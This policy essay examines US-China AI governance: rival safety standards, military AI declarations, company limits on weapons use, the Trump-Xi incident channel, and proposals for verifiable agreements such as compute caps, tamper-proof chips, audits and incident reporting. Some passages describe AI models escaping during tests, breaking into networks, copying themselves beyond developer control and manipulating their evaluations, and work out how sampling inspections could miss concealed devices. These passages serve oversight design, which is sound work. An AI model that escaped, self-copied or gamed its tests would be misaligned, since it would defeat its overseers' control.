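Zeng and colleagues, whose report has one co-leader in China and one in Britain, warn that AI governance is fragmenting and want widely accepted standards as soon as possible, within a system centred on the UN. Their concern is reasonable, because a Chinese developer may spend its testing budget on the content that TC260 lists, and an American one on cyberattacks, since those are the failures their governments punish. Each model could then pass its home country's tests with its other dangers barely examined. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones. If those models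 become the cheap default in dozens of countries, their weaknesses will spread with them.

Optimists can answer that companies will build to the strictest rule they face, through something like the Brussels effect. China is not pursuing a policy of isolation either, since in 2021 it set a target of bringing more than 85% of international standards into its national system. Competition for customers might also help. Blablová suggests that WAICO could make the world safer if it encouraged more rigorous testing of Chinese and other models. A government choosing between an American and a Chinese package could also ask both suppliers for the same evidence.

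This second view holds for requirements that are cheap to meet, hard to apply in one market but not another, and likely to be enforced somewhere. A four-hour reporting system meets the first condition and, for a company with worldwide operations, mostly the second. A requirement to stop training a dangerous model is too costly to meet the first, and none of the standards or founding texts compared here contains one. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the CEIAS collection, adds that fierce price competition leaves Chinese developers with very little profit, and so with less money for any test that a customer or regulator does not insist on.

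Rival standards are therefore likely to require similar paperwork but differ on which dangers developers look for. Their differences over near misses would be among the easiest to resolve. Washington and Beijing have a reason to try, since neither can properly use the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026 until both know which events to report.

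## Military AI and the understandings between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel is one of several understandings about AI that the United States and China have reached since 2024. Most of the others concern weapons or military crises. Larger groups of states have also tried to agree on military AI, with dwindling support from Washington and Beijing. Safety commitments are especially hard for armed forces to keep, because a commander who waits for a person to approve an attack may lose to one who doesn't.

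### Promises among many states

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and reissued it with a group of allies that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. States that endorse it commit to testing military AI rigorously, training the people who use it, having senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections.

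The February version also asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version left this out. A year later Biden obtained almost the same promise from Xi, whose government had never endorsed the declaration.

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Each produced a nonbinding text:

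| REAIM summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

REAIM lost signatures as its texts became more specific. The Hague text was a general call to action, while the A Coruña text contained 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Yasmin Afina, of the UN's disarmament research institute, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and Europe, so the text may not explain every missing signature. The civilian summits gained signatures as their texts became vaguer. Two weeks after A Coruña, Washington and Beijing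 both signed the vaguer New Delhi declaration.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

The UN talks in Geneva could lead to something stronger. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, and that governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path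 to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Decisions in this forum require consensus, so either country could still block the text in 2028. The United States also voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025, after voting for resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

China sounds more willing to accept a ban, but it defines the banned weapons narrowly. In 2022 it described an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its mission, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can evolve beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to count, the ban would allow any weapon with an off switch. Few armies want a weapon they can't stop, so China could support such a ban and give up very little.

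### What American rules require

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service says this can mean deciding how, when and where to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any radar it finds in a given area may have exercised enough judgement, even if the drone picks the target an hour later.

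A Pentagon directive requires most new autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials before development and another before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The Trump administration has ordered a revision of the directive, and because the directive is an internal document, Congress does not need to vote on the changes.

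Rules on nuclear weapons are firmer. A framework issued with Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Trump cancelled that memorandum in June 2026, which removed the framework's presidential basis. But the annual defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The American half of the understanding with Xi therefore has support in a statute that Trump cannot cancel alone. Outsiders know much less about the rules that govern China's nuclear forces.

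### Companies that set limits on military use

Google made the best-known company promise about weapons in 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but removed both promises in February 2025. In the announcement, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and argued that democracies should lead. Few other companies have linked the end of a promise so openly to rivalry between states. The explanation may be incomplete, since Google could also now compete for more defence contracts.

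OpenAI removed its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, ten months before Trump's election. It kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons.

Anthropic, by contrast, kept its limits at considerable cost. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, though he accepted that the weapons might one day be important for defence. Pentagon officials replied that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a product.

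Hegseth had threatened both to force Anthropic to supply the Pentagon and to label it a supply-chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as essential and the other as dangerous. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would apply the label.

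The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

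On 24 February, two days before Amodei's statement, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause training. Within a week, the company gave up one promise because of competition and kept another in defiance of its own government. A pause would have delayed every product it sold, while the two refusals mainly threatened its business with one very large customer. Even so, the refusals cost it enough to show that a company can keep an expensive promise.

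The refusals limited the Pentagon less because OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. According to OpenAI's published summary, the contract bars the use of its models to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The contract cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, and OpenAI says the 2023 standards will still apply if the policy changes. That would protect the limit from the coming revision, but the 2023 standards already allow autonomous weapons.

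Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 extended the argument beyond Anthropic to other contractors that restrict the government's use of their AI. After the Anthropic case, any company bidding for government AI work can see that it may lose the contract and spend years in court if it sets usage limits.

Chinese companies have less room to refuse their government openly, and it is harder for outsiders to learn whether they do. In October 2022, the Chinese robot maker Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other firms promised not to add weapons to their general-purpose robots. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back at a military exercise, and observers identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That could be true even if the robot was a Unitree model, since an army can buy one through a dealer and add the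 rifle itself.

### How AI entered the talks between Trump and Xi

Washington and Beijing have held their recent AI talks mostly through economic officials. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders established a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Officials discussed AI during trade negotiations in the United States shortly before Xi's visit in September. China's Ministry of Commerce called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The 2024 Geneva meeting was part of a different set of talks, so the two governments were starting again.

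Treasury Secretary Bessent focused on the incident channel at the meetings before the summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The results then appeared in separate American and Chinese lists. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American list, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

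| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the dialogue | Risks and benefits of "super intelligence" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | A bilateral communication channel |
| What to call the technology | Both countries will use "super intelligence" | China "respects" the American term |

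The two versions are nearly identical on the dialogue and the channel, which suggests officials negotiated those sentences together. They differ on the name. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence". When a reporter asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, according to Beijing News. It did not say China would adopt the term. The difference is minor, but it is an example of Washington announcing an agreement that Beijing described more cautiously.

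According to the Chinese list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to speed up this work. The memorandum could also help in an AI emergency, because an officer who sees an unexplained attack on a military network may not know whether a person or a model caused it.

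### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. At the summit, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)) and warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

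The Chinese record of the meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and Xinhua's longer report in Chinese adds a few details.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Humans "should always be involved" in military decisions | Xi said AI should always remain under human control |
| Autonomous military action | Both sides agreed to rule it out for major actions | Nothing recorded |
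| Safety risks | Before the trip, Bessent expected to exchange testing practices | Xi called for more communication and coordination |
| Wider cooperation on AI | Bessent stressed the need to keep the American lead | Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence" |
| Joint result | The agreement on military decisions | A plan to build "strategic stability" |

The Chinese reports do not record any agreement about military decisions. They list one joint result, the plan for the relationship as a whole, and attribute the sentence about human control to Xi alone. Xi may have agreed privately and preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have described Xi's general remark about human control as a military agreement. Without a joint text, outsiders cannot tell which happened.

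Bessent's wording varied within one interview, as AsiaOne quotes it. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched unless a human was involved.

These versions would have very different effects. For example, an officer might send a drone to patrol an area, where it finds and destroys a truck without further instructions. The promise about "any military decisions" might forbid this, although Directive 3000.09 can allow it. The promise about major operations would permit it, because a human launched the patrol and destroying a single truck is not a major operation. The narrower version would require almost no change from either army, since neither is known to let software start a war.

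"Involved" is also vague. If a system proposes 600 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer must approve each of them, the officer has 48 seconds per target, with no breaks, and can still truthfully claim to have been involved in every decision. In 2024 an Israeli intelligence officer told +972 Magazine he had spent about 20 seconds on each target that an AI system suggested in Gaza. The Israeli army disputed the magazine's account and said its analysts examined targets independently.

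### Did the November dialogue take place?

Both governments had promised another exchange on AI around November. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also described a Shenzhen dialogue on superintelligence.

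Neither the Chinese reports of the meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention a session at which officials did this. The leaders did discuss AI, and The Korea Times had interpreted the American promise of an exchange "by November" as a reference to their meeting. On that reading, both governments kept their word, but if they meant a working session between experts, there is no confirmation that it took place. An hour-long meeting that also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran would have left little time to compare methods for testing models.

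The incident channel is in a similar position. Both governments agreed in September to establish it, but in November Bessent was still describing it only as an agreed plan, and nobody has announced that it is working. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

### Chip controls and the talks

On 16 November, just before Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, which also cover advanced chips in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, remained the most powerful China could buy with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips.

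Chip controls had hindered the Geneva talks in 2024, but they did not stop the Shenzhen meeting or keep Xi from calling there for coordination on safety. The recent resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy was a new source of tension, but Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss it, according to AsiaOne.

Something similar happened after the nuclear statement of November 2024. Just over two weeks later, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and added about 140 companies to its trade blacklist. China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military uses. Neither government withdrew what it had said about nuclear weapons.

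So chip controls need not destroy an understanding about AI, but China had other reasons to keep the Shenzhen meeting friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two countries had a trade truce until 10 January 2027 and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Beijing might have reacted more strongly to the controls if it had had less to lose. The weeks around the end of the truce will therefore be a better test of the link between chips and AI safety than a summit at which both leaders wanted good news.

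The controls may also make future promises harder to check. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore knows which customers rent its chips, and an American supplier or an allied government can ask the operator about them. If Chinese developers lose access to these data centres and train their models at home, the United States will find it harder to learn what they are training.

### Can rivals keep narrow promises while refusing broad ones?

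Bessent thinks competition need not affect an agreement about a shared danger. The best evidence for this is the nuclear statement, which has lasted two years, through a change of president, a tariff war and repeated disputes over chips, and which neither government is known to have disowned. The logic is also plausible, because no leader gains from letting software decide to launch a nuclear war. A broad promise to slow AI development is different, because Trump thinks it would make the United States lose its lead.

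Narrow agreements also give officials a reason to keep meeting. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September summit mattered because, although it produced no major breakthrough, it set up working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

Sceptics can reply, in the spirit of Downs and colleagues, that the nuclear statement has survived because it has never required either government to do anything it didn't want to do. The statement would still be valuable if it reassured each side that the other had not automated its nuclear forces, because a government that feared this might automate its own. But it provides no evidence for that reassurance. Automation is also harder to verify than the number of missile silos, which governments can count by satellite, because the difference between a human decision and an automatic one may lie in a few lines of secret software.

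The Shenzhen understanding would be even harder to verify, because armies use far more conventional weapons than nuclear ones and use them every day in a war. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so an army that lets its drones continue without an operator has an advantage. This gives each side a military reason to leave the understanding as vague as Udinmwen found it.

China has also cut off talks on shared dangers over unrelated disputes, even when the talks were narrow and meant to avoid war. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled three sets of military talks. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

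Beijing has also linked the new AI dialogue to the wider relationship. A foreign ministry spokesperson said on 28 September that it was part of building "strategic stability" between the two countries, according to Xinhua's Japanese service. At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on AI and warned Trump to avoid major disruptions over Taiwan. An American arms sale to Taiwan could therefore end the AI talks even if both governments still wanted them. The talks also depend on the two leaders' rapport, which is a weak basis for them. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

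The incident channel may have a better chance than the military understanding, at least for some incidents. Suppose a Chinese model escapes during a test and breaks into American power companies. If Beijing says nothing, Washington may mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. If Beijing gives a warning, it embarrasses itself and reveals something about the model. Suppose also that being mistaken for an attacker would be 100 times as bad for Beijing as giving the warning. Beijing should then give the warning whenever silence carries more than a 1% chance of that mistake. The ratio is invented, but the example suggests that governments will use the channel for incidents that look like attacks and keep quiet about the many near misses that don't.

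Bessent's claim therefore holds best for promises that each government would probably keep anyway, such as human control of nuclear launches, and for warnings that protect the government giving them. It is much weaker for battlefield weapons, where breaking a promise could bring an advantage and would be very hard to detect. Even the stronger promises depend on the two countries still talking.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If the Chinese account mentions human involvement in military decisions, China will have confirmed Bessent's version of what happened in Shenzhen for the first time.

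## Designs meant to make commitments last

Many of the promises made since 2023 have weaknesses that are obvious from their text, and researchers have proposed several designs to fix them. No two rival governments have yet tried any of these designs on frontier AI, so the case for them rests mostly on argument and analogy.

### An agreement with a planned end

A state that agrees to limit its AI will want to know when the limit ends. If that is unclear, it may refuse to sign, or sign and leave when it loses patience. Finke addresses this problem for an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. He assumes that China and the NATO states have signed and that a country outside the agreement could still become a competitor.

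The cap would last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out when the parties could safely raise it, taking account of rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve the organisation's conditions. If they could not agree by the end of the fifth year, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

Finke postpones the conditions because every existing candidate has a serious flaw. The table gives Finke's grades for four of them. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, and sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state.

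| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety and preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to check, but developers could spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. If ending the cap depended on avoiding incidents, a state that wanted to keep it could cause them on purpose. Everyone wants better safety, but nobody has an adequate test for it. In one experiment Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

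A party could leave early only in extraordinary circumstances and with four months' notice, a period based on how quickly a data centre can be built. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale site takes 12 months, but one developer finished a frontier facility in about four, and Finke plans for the faster case. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to train a model at the cap and started building a site for them on 1 March, a signatory that gave notice that day would be free of the cap on 1 July, just as the outsider's site opened. If the notice period were six months, the outsider could train without a limit for two months while the signatories were still bound. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if every capable country had signed.

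This plan needs an organisation that does not exist and a reliable way to check the cap. A state that wants to escape can also do so without an extraordinary event, by rejecting the organisation's conditions, refusing an extension and waiting for the cap to expire at the end of the fifth year. Keeping the cap in place until the parties agreed to raise it would close that loophole, but fewer states would sign. Five years is also far longer than the roughly 19 months that a pause could sustain itself in Gan's main example.

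### Chips that prove how their owners use them

A cap does little good if states cannot check compliance. Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The second processor could certify what the chip had done, or block a computation that broke agreed rules.

Neither Washington nor Beijing would trust a device that the other had designed. One solution is to give each device two of these processors, one from each side, and lock it whenever their outputs differ. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be useless without a matching flaw in the other. Aarne and Petrie think the added security overhead would be bearable, for example if it rose from 5% to 10%.

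The two sides would also need inspectors in the factories and a register of chip plants, AI chips and data centres. Inspectors might take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With ten altered devices, it would be only 1%. Ten chips are far too few to train a frontier model in secret, but a single altered device may be enough to copy a model out of a data centre. Sampling would therefore be much better at enforcing a limit on training than at preventing theft.

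The main difficulty is that the technology might take "several years" to develop, according to an estimate cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Meanwhile, factories will keep making chips without the device. Because it cannot monitor those chips, governments would have to declare their older chips honestly, and only each other's intelligence agencies could catch them if they did not.

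### Auditors with access to company secrets

Outside auditors could start sooner, and they address the problem that a company usually decides for itself whether it has kept its promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to information the company does not publish. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with outside standards and examine models that only its own staff use. An audit of released products alone would not have caught the danger that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

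Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the whole organisation. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

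Findings would expire when the facts behind them changed. If auditors approved a model's safeguards in March and the company retrained the model in May, it could not cite the approval in June.

Much of the system needed to support auditing did not exist when the paper appeared in January 2026. The paper proposes an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It also proposes ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Under the White House accord of September 2026, the six signatories hire their own auditors, so that dependence remains.

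The lower levels are not enough between rival states. Beijing has little reason to believe an American auditor who partly relies on an American company's word, particularly if it suspects the US government is helping the company hide a project. Only the fourth level would address that suspicion. For now, audits are better suited to promises companies make to their own public and regulators.

### Promises about how a leader would use its power

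A state may keep to every limit it has accepted and still frighten its rivals. If China's leaders thought American AI would soon let the United States destroy the Chinese state, they might attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, a promise that would not require it to stop building AI.

Making large sacrifices is a poor way for a government to show that it is peaceful. A peaceful government would give up a great deal to avoid being attacked, but an aggressive one would give up at least as much because it hopes to dominate everyone later, so a rival could not tell them apart. Reputation is also a weak guarantee, since a state with overwhelming power might stop caring what others think of it.

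A penalty that applies only if the promise is broken should work better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. But a deposit worth 5% of the American economy today would be worth only 0.5% of it if AI made the economy ten times larger. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept anything so drastic today.

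They also suggest more ordinary measures. The government could have developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. The wording of such a law would matter. A 2014 war powers bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered a quick attack with AI-designed weapons.

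Such modest steps could be enough if the rival is uncertain. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that AI can give any state this much power, a 50% chance that the United States gets it first, and a 40% chance that Washington would then use it to destroy China. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance that the United States destroys China. If a new law cut the last figure to 20%, that chance would fall to 5%. If Beijing were willing to go to war over any risk above 8%, the law would prevent a war. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a promise can be useful without being perfectly credible.

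Governments change, so Beijing would expect a future American president to revoke a promise of restraint, as Trump revoked Biden's AI order. A statute would be harder to undo, but a law about AI-derived weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were close.

### Warning signs with agreed responses

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues for a pact between the two countries that does not depend on good intentions. Wagman, a former chair of the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, thinks they need to agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants.

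Negotiators would choose signs that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards, and decide in advance which development steps would slow or stop if those signs appeared, rather than limit the pace of development permanently. Possible signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual jumps in computing use. For example, the two governments might agree that once AI completed half of a developer's research tasks unaided, the developer would stop training a successor until it had shown both governments that its safeguards worked.

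This is easier to sign than Finke's cap because countries give up almost nothing until a warning sign appears. But they must then make the whole sacrifice at once, when the leading developer has the most to gain by continuing. The American companies would probably reach each sign first, and they would lose their lead in a long pause unless China had agreed to stop at the same time. A pact would therefore have to state whether both countries must stop when a warning sign appears in one.

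The two sides would also need to measure the signs in the same way, and only company records show how much research AI is doing. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that each side is better off complying. The pact would therefore require a good deal of trust in the measurements, though none in the other side's motives.

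It is also unclear who would punish cheating. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become wary of them. The task force has never listed the United States or China. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country. Penalties from Washington and its allies would confirm that fear.

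### Which designs might come too late

All these designs assume that governments will still be able to restrain AI when they are ready to. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that they may not be. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The paper lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder. Four are reversible, such as states refusing inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the training of a catastrophically dangerous model.

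The argument depends on how many more chips it takes to train a model than to run it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, while running it takes a single cluster of a few chips. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted every copy, so governments would have to monitor far more computers.

Better methods also keep reducing the computing power that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, it would take about 410 after five years (the length of Finke's cap) at the slow rate, or about 28 after two years at the fast rate. A fixed cap would stop working unless governments kept lowering it or restricted research as well.

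Barnett concludes that governments should act early because nobody knows where the point of no return is. But it could also be a long way off, so this uncertainty is a poor reason for an immediate halt. Barnett's main recommendations, such as keeping track of chips and requiring companies to report incidents, are much less burdensome than a halt, so weaker evidence is enough to justify them.

If the window does close within a few years, parts of each design would probably come too late:

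| Design | What could start soon | What might come too late |
|---|---|---|
| Planned end | A fixed term and a notice period | Conditions that require proof that advanced AI is safe |
| Chip hardware | A chip register, inspectors on site, location tracking in new chips | Tamper-proof devices in most of the world's AI chips |
| Audits | The first two levels of assurance | The two highest levels |
| Restraint by the leader | Laws on the use of force, published rules for AI behaviour | Large deposits of chips abroad |
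| Warning signs | Shared capability tests and incident data | Any sign that a model has already passed |

Chip hardware is the most exposed, because it takes years to develop and then years to manufacture. If researchers cannot yet measure whether a model could automate AI research, negotiators would have to set the thresholds for warning signs low to be safe, and developers would face pauses that later looked unnecessary.

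One of Barnett's recommendations may also undermine another. Barnett wants export controls to keep chipmaking in few hands, and wants the United States and China to trust each other enough to allow mutual inspections. Beijing's resentment of such controls would make that trust harder to build.

### Redrafting the promise to report incidents

Reporting incidents is among the measures that could start soon, and Washington and Beijing have already agreed to a channel for it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A version with the missing terms might read:

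1. **Trigger.** Each government will notify the other when an AI system developed or run on its territory enters computers without permission, or copies itself outside its developer's control, whether or not anyone is harmed.
2. **Deadline.** It will send a first notice within 24 hours of the developer's discovery and a fuller account within 15 days.
3. **Check.** Once a year, auditors acceptable to both governments will examine a random sample of each frontier developer's incident records. They will tell both governments only how many reportable incidents they found and how many had gone unreported.
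4. **Exit.** Either government may leave after 12 months' notice, for a reason connected with AI incidents. Neither may suspend the agreement over another dispute.

The trigger would cover near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Disclosing them would embarrass the country responsible and hint to its rival what the newest models can do. Limiting the trigger to break-ins on the other country's territory would reduce these drawbacks, but each side would then learn nothing from most of the other's accidents.

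The deadline requires more of Washington than it seems to. The federal government cannot report incidents it has not heard about, no federal law requires developers to disclose them, and California's usual 15-day limit is too slow. Congress would have to require faster reporting, and China would have to make clear that its rules cover developers as well as breached networks. Some early notices would also be wrong, because a company may not know within a day whether a person or a model was responsible.

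The check is the most demanding addition. If auditors sample a share s of the records and a government has concealed c incidents, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − s)ᶜ. With five concealed incidents, a 10% sample gives a 41% chance and a 30% sample gives 83%. But a larger sample exposes more secrets, and no sample can find an incident that a company never wrote down. Each government would have to open its leading developers' records to auditors its rival accepts. A government could do some of the checking itself for break-ins on its own territory, by comparing the notices with the attacks its experts had traced.

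The exit clause can be stricter than Finke's because reporting incidents doesn't limit anyone's AI, so a state has little need to leave quickly. The stricter clause would deprive each government of a way to show displeasure. China could no longer lawfully suspend the channel over an American arms sale to Taiwan, and an American president could not cancel it overnight. Either could still ignore a message, but doing so would breach the agreement.

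MacCarthy and Schonander, of the Brookings Institution, would probably think this too ambitious. They argue that regular technical exchanges are more realistic than formal arms-control-style agreements. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want the two governments to get into the habit of talking. That is a good argument against insisting on the check now, since negotiating it could take longer than the present goodwill lasts, but a weaker one against the trigger and the deadline. Officials could start with a one-page list of reportable events, a time limit and the names of the people to call, then negotiate the check after they had exchanged a few real notices.
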